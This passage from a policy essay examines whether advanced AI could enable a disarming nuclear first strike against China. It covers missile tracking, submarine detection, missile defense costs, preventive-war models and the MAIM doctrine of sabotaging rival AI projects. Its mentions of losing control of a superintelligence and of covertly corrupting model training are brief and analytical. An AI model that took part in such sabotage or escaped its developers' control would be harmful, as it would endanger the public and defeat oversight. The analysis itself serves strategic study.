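Linked failures can change these odds sharply, sometimes in the attacker's favor. Suppose the attack on all 100 targets depends on one tracking network that works 95 percent of the time, and the attacker destroys every target if it works and none if it fails. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of a perfect strike rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent, with a 5 percent chance that all 100 weapons survive. A real attack would fall between fully independent and fully linked failures, because some mistakes would affect one truck and others, such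 as a wrong idea of what Chinese decoys look like, would affect every truck at once.

The attacker also has to know its chances in advance, as the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues in an essay in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. A disarming strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can try out together, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate how likely it is to succeed. If 1,000 steps all have to go right, the plan works 37 percent of the time when each step is 99.9 percent reliable and 90 percent of the time when each is 99.99 percent reliable. To be 95 percent confident that a single step is at least 99.9 percent reliable, planners would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row.

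The attacker could rehearse parts of the plan by following Chinese trucks for years and checking its guesses against later evidence. But it couldn't rehearse the last day of a crisis, when crews would move to places they had never used and bring out decoys they had kept hidden.

### Tracking missiles on trucks

AI could help most with finding truck-mounted launchers, by combining data from many sensors. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, and a large enough constellation could photograph China almost continuously. Human analysts could not look at all those images, but software could compare them with photographs and intercepted radio signals and work out where each launcher had gone. Such tracking is a central worry in China. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, says the Chinese fear that the United States could strike as soon as a weapon left its hiding place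 or started moving, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a news report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker would need to watch it until the last moment and change its own missile's aim in flight. At 40 kilometers an hour, a launcher can travel 10 kilometers in the 15 minutes the missile might take to reach it, and so could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometers.

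False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose there are 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks of similar size, and software recognizes 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the other trucks for launchers. It will flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 other trucks, so only 9 percent of its alarms will be real. Requiring a second, equally accurate sensor to agree raises this to about 91 percent, provided the two sensors' mistakes are unrelated. A good decoy undoes the improvement because it fools both sensors for the same reason.

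Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a general argument from problems like this in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon summarizes it, Geist argues that no computer, perhaps not even a quantum one, could combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike, because the work grows too fast with the number of objects and possible explanations. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

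Geist is probably right that perfect tracking is out of reach, but an attacker might not need it. Results about intractable problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. Finding 97 percent of the launchers would be enough if the attacker had some way to deal with the rest. Geist's argument about missing information is stronger. If a launcher is in a tunnel with three exits and the crew picks one by rolling dice, a better computer can't predict which exit they will use.

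### Finding submarines

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes several ways of finding submarines from space. Under some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar can detect. Satellites could also shine laser pulses into the sea, which Pimpale says can reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, though only in clear weather. Both methods give only occasional sightings, so a navy would need underwater drones that can operate on their own for long periods to keep following a submarine. AI could plausibly make such drones much better.

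Finding and following submarines is harder than this makes it sound. A wake fades and is easily confused with ordinary waves, and a captain who knows about the satellites can go deeper or slow down to leave less of a wake. A small battery-powered drone can't keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine for long, so an attacker would need a great many drones and a way for them to report from under water without being detected. But submarines have been tracked before. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, notes that the United States managed to track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s.

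The United States might have to find one or two loud Chinese submarines in waters it already watches, while China would have to find several very quiet American ones in the Pacific and the Atlantic, far from its own bases. So AI could take away China's deterrent at sea long before it threatened America's, though China would lose less than America would because so few of its warheads are at sea. If submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, a country could move its own to places where an enemy can't send forces to hunt them. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion of Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China.

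### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defense matters most in combination with a first strike. On its own, the current American system would be almost useless against China or Russia, and it isn't designed to stop their missiles. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If four are fired at each warhead, they have a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but the supply runs out after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is only 63 percent.

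The same small defense system can make a first strike that seemed certain to bring disaster look fairly safe on paper. Suppose a good first strike leaves China with five missiles, each carrying one warhead. The defender can fire eight interceptors at each missile, and if their failures are independent, the defender has a 99 percent chance of stopping all five.

Small changes by China would undo this. If the five missiles carry three warheads each, as China's DF-41 probably can, 44 interceptors have only about a 21 percent chance of stopping all 15 warheads. Cheap decoys would use up interceptors too. Interceptors of the same design are also likely to fail for the same reasons, so firing eight at one warhead helps less than calculated.

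Pimpale therefore expects an attacker to build far larger defenses, with thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Far fewer would be overhead when missiles launch, because most of a constellation is on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. The idea of putting interceptors in orbit goes back to Brilliant Pebbles, an American project of the 1980s that the government dropped because of its cost. The US is already pursuing space-based interceptors through its Golden Dome program.

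### Pimpale's case for a practical first strike

According to Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an attacker needs to do six things at once: stop the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks none of these is physically impossible, but that doing them all has always cost too much.

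The key measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins the spending race. The advantage shifts to the country building interceptors if their price falls to $100,000 because AI does most of the engineering. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, without superintelligence or better robots. The country leading in AI could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build missiles.

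He supports this with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, which is nearly all office work. Components might also get cheaper. Satellites use star trackers to work out which way they are pointing. A star tracker can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales.

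Pimpale thinks better accuracy would make leaders somewhat less reluctant to attack. With an average error of a few meters, an attacker could use much smaller warheads, and he estimates that deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands.

Surprise would also help, by reducing the number of weapons the attacker has to find. In the longer version, Pimpale calls a surprise peacetime attack the most feasible kind, because only a handful of submarines are in unknown places then. If there were five hard targets instead of 100, and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all five 77 percent of the time, assuming everything else went perfectly. Surprise would help especially against China, which stores most of its warheads at a few sites and would need time to fit them to missiles. But Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack is much more likely to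 follow a period of tension, when China would have that time.

Pimpale argues convincingly that these problems interact, so progress on tracking makes a modest defense more valuable. The cost argument is weaker. If AI did all the research, administration and sales at those two companies for free, their remaining costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of today's, a twofold to threefold saving. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Some production costs are also for office work, but much of the rest pays for materials and welders. A company that builds 100,000 interceptors already spreads its design costs over so many units that free design would save little on each.

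Even a tenfold saving might not be enough. In his example, the interceptor's price has to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. After a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and the defender needs several interceptors for each missile. The United States could still afford to spend that much more than a rival with a few surviving missiles, but not more than one that had seen the satellites going up and built several hundred extra missiles.

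That warning is important because the projects are hard to hide. Pimpale estimates that once a country had a large enough AI lead, it would take two to five years to build what it needed. He suggests that it could disguise weapons in orbit as something else, such as data centers, but concedes that a spy could expose the scheme. China has spent about six years on its silo fields and still hasn't finished them. Pimpale acknowledges that it could make decoys and dig tunnels much faster, but he expects the side with better AI to answer each countermeasure more quickly than the other can invent the next.

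### What a weaker state can still do

Fearon thinks the defender has a firm advantage. He argues that nuclear weapons are revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. To remove that protection, AGI would have to allow either a fully successful first strike or an almost perfect defense against nuclear attack, and a defender with less advanced AI can make both much harder.

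Some of its measures are simple. Commanders can scatter their forces to randomly chosen locations, for example by tossing a coin in a closed room. AGI can't predict the toss because it can't get the detailed physical information it would need. Fearon also expects military networks to stay fairly secure from remote attack if engineers physically separate them from outside networks and give both ends of a radio link printed tables of random codes.

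A country can also stop relying on missiles. Russia, worried about American missile defense, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. A frightened government might place weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits, or smuggle them into its enemy's territory before a war. In 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into the country. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop weapons like these, and the attacker could never be sure it had found them all.

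These options make a disarming strike much less attractive, but their widespread use would be dangerous. A weapon hidden abroad is hard to guard and recall, and anyone who discovered one would probably take it as preparation for an attack. Fearon argues that AI won't end mutual vulnerability, but he accepts that countries could create new risks while restoring their ability to retaliate.

He makes a stronger case that an attacker could not be sure of success than that AI would not tempt a leader to take more risks. He concedes that AGI might reduce the damage an attacker should expect. A president who expected to lose two cities instead of 50 would still have strong reasons to avoid war, but might take more risks in a crisis over Taiwan. Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher chance of nuclear war. If AI reduced the losses America expected,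 Washington could bid higher and Beijing would know it, so China's deterrent could weaken even if nobody could take it away.

Pimpale's strongest reply is that the defender may respond too slowly. Fearon assumes that the defender will notice the danger and respond in time, and says that how well it does so will depend on politics and organization. Governments do sometimes ignore warnings for years. But a country can keep its deterrent without matching every American advance, as long as it keeps a few dozen weapons that the United States can't locate. It can hide them by digging more tunnels than it has missiles, which doesn't depend on the state of its AI industry.

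The RAND report on AI and warfare by Heitzenrater, Geist, Burdette and colleagues also gives deception a large role. It considers hiding versus finding, quantity versus quality, centralized versus decentralized command, and the contest in cyberspace. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) concludes that the American military should use AI in ways that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". The recommendation to use deception suggests that Burdette and his colleagues don't expect AI to find everything.

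The contests also overlap. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. Cheap mass production could give the finder more drones to follow submarines and the hider more decoys. The hider probably gains more, because a decoy only has to look like a launcher for an hour or so, while a drone has to work for months at sea. But the report is a preliminary assessment of warfare in general, and because Geist co-wrote it, it isn't fully independent support for his view of nuclear war.

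### What Chinese researchers fear

People in China's armed forces take the danger seriously. On November 23, 2026, the New York Times published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that military researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. America's lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

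Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that, in a hypothetical case, AI could cut the time the United States needs to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. But a faster decision wouldn't help the United States find a mobile missile launcher hidden in a tunnel. Kristensen and Korda think nuclear command systems today use AI mainly for support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not for choosing targets or deciding whether to launch.

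Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gives a more careful version of the fear, telling the Times that China has to consider whether, in an extreme case, the United States might use AI for reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defense to weaken China's ability to strike back, according to 聯合新聞網. This is close to Pimpale's argument. Sun says such risks weigh heavily in China's strategic calculations.

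La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) rightly points out that the review documents fears. The review doesn't show that AI can already locate China's missiles, and it includes no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers everywhere have reasons to emphasize threats, since doing so helps them get funding, and what they publish may differ from what Xi Jinping hears in private. The number of studies is still decent evidence that the concern is widespread among the people who advise China's missile forces.

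Some researchers in China study how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past American defenses. Others warn that AI in China's own command system could amplify false data.

### How belief can change the arsenals

A government may build more weapons without proof that its existing ones are vulnerable. If Beijing thinks the United States could destroy each of 100 missiles with 99 percent probability, it would see a 37 percent chance of losing them all. With 300 missiles, that chance falls to 5 percent, and three survive on average. Tripling the force is expensive but straightforward, and it works whether or not the fear is justified. The Times review suggests that the fear could also make China less willing to accept limits on an arsenal that is already much smaller than America's.

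Washington sees the new missiles but not the fear that led China to build them. If China builds 300 more silos, an American planner who wants two warheads for every Chinese silo needs 600 more, on top of those needed to deter Russia. Since New START expired, no treaty has limited how many warheads the United States can deploy. China would then see the extra American warheads as confirmation of its fear.

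The other response is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. This keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it leaves leaders very little time. Pimpale estimates that they need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch, while a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, China's leaders may come to think that they have to launch on warning or risk losing the whole arsenal.

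The Pentagon believes China is moving this way. It points to the new silos, which hold missiles that can launch quickly; a growing early-warning system, which probably had five satellites by early 2025; and exercises in launching after a warning. In one drill in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the battalion's commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot. It is unclear from the report of the exercise whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

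Kristensen and colleagues read the evidence more cautiously. China may only want to be able to disperse and launch quickly in a crisis, and they find little sign that it has abandoned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. China can't launch most of its warheads on warning while it keeps them in storage. Xi has also purged many senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, and may not want to hand warheads to their replacements. The clearest sign of a real change would be large numbers of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

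Exaggerated reports about American AI are dangerous because they make launch on warning look better than it is, without reducing the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the policy carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a mistaken launch, or about 3 percent over 30 years. That risk could be worth accepting if the policy cut the yearly chance of an American first strike from 1 in 100 to almost zero, but not if that chance was only 1 in 100,000 to begin with. Nobody knows the true numbers, but false alarms do happen. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the system was wrong.

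A larger arsenal is probably the safer of the two responses. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that it could make China's leaders less worried about losing their weapons and so less likely to overreact. How safe it is depends largely on where the new missiles are kept. A missile in a silo is safest if it is launched before the enemy's warheads arrive, so its owner has a reason to act on a warning that might be false. If the missile is deep in a mountain, or on a truck that nobody can find, its owner can wait to find out whether an attack has really happened.

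## Would the side that is falling behind attack first?

A government that fears for its nuclear weapons can build more of them, but it could also attack before its rival gets stronger. An open attack would make sense only if its leaders expected a large and sudden loss of power and thought they could escape nuclear retaliation. The United States and China are unlikely to be in that position. They are much more likely to secretly sabotage each other's AI projects, and the main danger is that the sabotage escalates.

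### Why a promise isn't enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Thirty years before his essay on AGI, James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, which can lead each side to expect victory. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a state that is gaining power can't guarantee that it won't use that power later. Its leaders may sincerely promise to respect their rival's interests, but no court can enforce the promise, and they or their successors can demand more once the state is stronger. A declining state may therefore choose to fight now even if it knows exactly how strong its rival is and believes the rival's current leaders mean well.

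The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make up for each small change with a concession. The declining state risks little by waiting another year, since it could still fight then on nearly the same terms. If power shifts all at once, the rising state may be unable to offer a large enough concession today. Power could shift unusually fast if AI systems take over AI research.

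### When attacking would pay

Suppose two states are contesting something worth 1 in total, such as influence over East Asia. The declining state expects to win a share *p*₁ by fighting now, but only *p*₂ by fighting after the shift in power. The chance that the shift happens is *q*, and a war would cost the two sides *c* between them. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if:

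*q* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) > *c*

The left side is the share the declining state expects to lose by waiting. Suppose *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.1 and *c* is 0.3. The declining state expects to lose 0.4 if the shift is certain, so it attacks, but only 0.2 if the shift is 50 percent likely, in which case it waits. It attacks whenever the shift is more than 75 percent likely.

Both sides' losses from fighting matter because the rising state would also give up something to avoid a war. Suppose each side's losses equal 0.15 of the stakes. If they fight now, each gets half the stakes minus its losses, or 0.35. After the shift, the rising state could win 0.9 by fighting and keep 0.75 after its losses, so it would never leave its rival more than 0.25. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now. Both would do better still if the rising state could commit to keeping 0.55 and leaving its rival 0.45.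 In this example, the states go to war only because that promise isn't credible.

The formula assumes that the rising state makes the most generous offer that would still be worthwhile for it. If it offered less, the other side would find war attractive sooner. The formula also assumes that war settles the matter, whereas an attack on data centers might delay the shift in power by only a year or two.

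### What nuclear weapons do to the costs

A loss of 0.3 is far too low an estimate for a war that might go nuclear. If a nuclear exchange would add a loss five times the value of what the two sides are fighting over, even a small chance of one makes preventive war a bad choice.

| Chance of a nuclear exchange | Expected cost of war | How likely the shift must be for war to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | More than 75 percent |
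| 1 percent | 0.35 | More than 87.5 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.40 | War never pays |
| 10 percent | 0.80 | War never pays |

The multiple of five is arbitrary, and leaders who expected to lose their country might choose a lower one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat would be worse than the risk of nuclear war. If the harm from a nuclear exchange were only twice the stakes, war could be worthwhile at any risk of an exchange below 5 percent. But nuclear weapons limit how much the declining state stands to lose, because its rival's AI lead probably couldn't take away its ability to retaliate.

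Sabotage looks likely to bring the attacker much smaller losses, because it may kill nobody and the attacker can deny it. Suppose it brings a loss of 0.02 and halves the chance of a shift that was otherwise certain. The attacker's expected loss from the shift then falls by 0.2, ten times the loss from the sabotage. By this reckoning, sabotage would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a nuclear exchange was below 3.6 percent, and most leaders would probably guess that the chance was far lower.

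Leaders who think they can sabotage a rival's AI program without starting a war could be wrong, especially if they have to keep doing it. A government that sabotages its rival ten times, with a 1 percent chance of nuclear escalation each time, runs a total risk of almost 10 percent. The victim also doesn't know where the attacker plans to stop. Data centers run software for hospitals and banks as well as AI research, and an intruder in a power plant that supplies a data center could be preparing a much larger blackout.

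### What governments have done before

In theory, the United States had a strong case for attacking the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons and expected to lose that monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes, though he mostly wanted to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called in a speech for a war to "compel cooperation for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. NSC-68, a major policy review from that spring, had already rejected preventive war, partly because American bombs might not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Europe. Many Americans would also have found such an attack repugnant, a factor that formal models can easily omit.

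China was much weaker when the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered crippling its nuclear program. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about acting against the program or accepting American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the following year concluded that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power very little and that strikes would probably only delay the program. In September 1964 Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. In terms of the formula, American officials thought *p*₁ − *p*₂ was small.

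Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons program. Inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran suffered years of sabotage, including Stuxnet, before Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but afterward international inspectors could not account for its most highly enriched uranium. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, made a limited response, giving warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar.

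These cases fit the theory fairly well. Governments attacked when the target couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and held back when they expected a wide war or little benefit. But there are only a few cases, and in each one the attacker was the stronger side, whereas China would be attacking a country that was ahead of it. The closest precedent is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, cites it in the collection by Kreps and colleagues as an example of a disastrous war that began in strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

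### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his two coauthors think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his coauthors are Google's former chief executive and the founder of Scale AI.

The argument is that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of it, in which case the AI itself might be the danger. A state that saw such a project coming would therefore try to stop it, beginning with espionage. It might then secretly interfere with the training of a new model so that the result was disappointing. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so the rival might not realize it had been sabotaged.

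If secret methods failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because the leading country would expect all this, conclude that it couldn't finish a bid for dominance, and either slow down or accept inspections. They think this is already the default situation, and that governments can make it safer by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them.

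The activity they most want to deter is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without humans.

### Could a rival see it coming?

To sabotage a project at the right moment, a government has to know how far along it is. In 1949, American and British weather planes carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that the arrival of superintelligence would leave no comparable physical evidence. Even the developers might take some time to agree on what they had built.

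Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival has begun a decisive leap. Spies would detect 90 percent of real leaps, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. An alarm would be right only about a third of the time. In the earlier example, war was the better choice only if the shift was more than 75 percent likely, so this alarm wouldn't justify starting a war. It might well justify a smaller step such as sabotage, but most of the sabotaged projects would have posed no immediate threat.

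Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity. He adds that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both sides would be constantly ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want inspections so that governments don't have to rely on spies, and they think the threat of sabotage would give a reluctant government a reason to accept inspectors. They are right that the problem comes from the race itself, but a doctrine of attacking once a project becomes dangerous makes every intelligence error more dangerous, and it would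 have to work for some time before any inspectors arrived.

It is also unclear what would count as crossing the line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that China would see no sudden change to react to. AI already leads a growing share of research at Anthropic, and no particular percentage marks the start of a recursion.

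Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down its power grid. They also think that recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing, because a national blackout is obvious once it happens, even if nobody defined it beforehand, while two governments could sincerely disagree about whether an AI laboratory was doing anything new.

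Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive at a single moment that a rival could detect. He expects it to come in many small steps, earlier in some fields than others, and often to take years to produce a practical advantage. If he is right, Powell's argument about slow shifts applies and neither side has much reason to attack. If AI research speeds up as much as Hendrycks and his coauthors fear, a side could have a much stronger reason to attack and very little time to check.

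### Could an attack work, and would it deter anyone?

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Developers could also train a model across many sites or move the work underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying the largest data centers would be extremely difficult. It would take three to five times as long as usual construction, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the rival could sabotage the site during construction.

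Both arguments have some merit, because an attacker could easily damage a single data center but would struggle to stop a whole industry. The United States has far more computing power, spread over more companies, so China would probably find it harder to cripple American AI than the United States would to cripple Chinese AI. An attack on one training run might delay the leading company by a few months, and another American company could take the lead in that time.

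The leading country also has to expect sabotage to harm it more than slowing down would. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in an earlier RAND critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a government that stops its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival has destroyed, so it might as well keep racing and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated sabotage would still slow the leader and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the leader kept going anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

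The threat of American retaliation is the strongest reason for China to hold back. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and that an attack on American soil would invite a fierce response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts to stop a project, not to punish an attack. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. But a saboteur still has to worry about how the victim will respond, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

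Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three steps and gives each a rough probability. He sees a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

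By the same numbers, there is a 17 percent chance that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. That wouldn't necessarily mean war, since Washington might rebuild in better-protected sites, but it is the most dangerous outcome of the three steps. Delaney's figures are personal judgments, and the second seems high for anything beyond cyberattacks. As Mueller suggests, China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then steal the results, so wrecking their laboratories would be counterproductive. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials see a gradual contest with no moment of defeat approaching. Chinese military researchers' fears for their missiles suggest that this view could change.

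Russia may have more reason to attack than China does. It has a much larger nuclear arsenal, a weak AI industry and little prospect of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. The leading country could also attack first to keep its advantage. If the United States developed AGI and saw China close behind, it would face a commitment problem too, since China couldn't credibly promise to stay in second place.

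### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller describes three ways to avert a preventive attack. One is for a government to protect its AI industry by defending, hiding or hardening its sites and keeping spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. This requires heavy spending in advance and may slow the industry's work, and an attacker can look for weaknesses the defender has missed. Mueller also counts striking the attacker's forces first as a form of protection, though doing so could start the war the policy was meant to prevent.

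Washington could try to deter an attack on its AI program by threatening to retaliate, which takes few resources unless it has to carry out the threat. Threatening the attacker's own AI program might not deter a country that is losing the race, because it would gladly give up its weaker program to destroy a stronger one. Washington would therefore have to threaten something else the attacker values, and the attacker may doubt that Washington would risk a wider war over a damaged training run.

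The remaining approach is to make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or allowing inspections. This most directly addresses the commitment problem but can run into it too, because a government can later withdraw the technology or expel the inspectors. Mueller thinks benefits work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. These policies can also undermine one another, because a country can't protect its data centers as well as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival.

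RAND's more recent proposals favor protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In terms of the formula, a resilient industry makes an attack on the United States less useful, while good countermeasures reduce what the United States would lose if China pulled ahead. An American president would then have less reason to attack first.

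Mazarr has a similar plan, Resilient Equilibrium. He would add formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programs, though he accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind.

MAIM and Rideout differ on whether data centers should be protected. Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose MAIM, want both countries to leave their largest AI projects open to sabotage, and Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity as one policy that would follow from supporting it. Frelinger and Mueller, who propose Rideout, want to make the projects hard to disrupt. The practical case for protection is stronger, because a laboratory that China can sabotage is also one that China, Russia or a criminal group can steal from. But a protected American lead might frighten China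 more than an exposed one. Rideout would work best if China also protected its own projects and believed that it could survive coming second.

### Is a fast race or a long wait more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows how far the other has got. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders misread each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more open development would shorten this period. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so make fewer mistakes.

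Openness would help if leaders were exaggerating the threat. A government that thought a decisive shift was 90 percent likely, when the true chance was 30 percent, might call off an attack after seeing better evidence. But the commitment problem remains even when both sides know the facts. In the earlier example, a government that thinks the shift is 50 percent likely waits. If it could find out for certain, it would attack in the half of cases where the shift was coming. Kreps's argument works best if openness comes with some way to limit how large or sudden the shift is.

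Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous. Companies in a hurry test their models less. Outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. The leading developers' safety policies also allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Governments took many years to build the habits and hotlines that made the Cold War somewhat stable, but AI could change the military balance in weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike on incomplete evidence.

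The two also disagreed about timing. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then looks much more like Brundage's forecast. If AGI is that close, the period of ambiguity won't be long even if governments don't hurry, and they already have little time left to build trust.

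Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share Brundage's worry about racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that the United States could lose a race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds. They see good reasons to doubt that there would be a preventive war: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's program, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could plainly see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan would increase the danger, since attacks on data centers would seem less extreme once fighting had begun.

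They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Mueller similarly advises Washington not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces. That advice will be hard to follow while AI companies raise money by promising enormous power.

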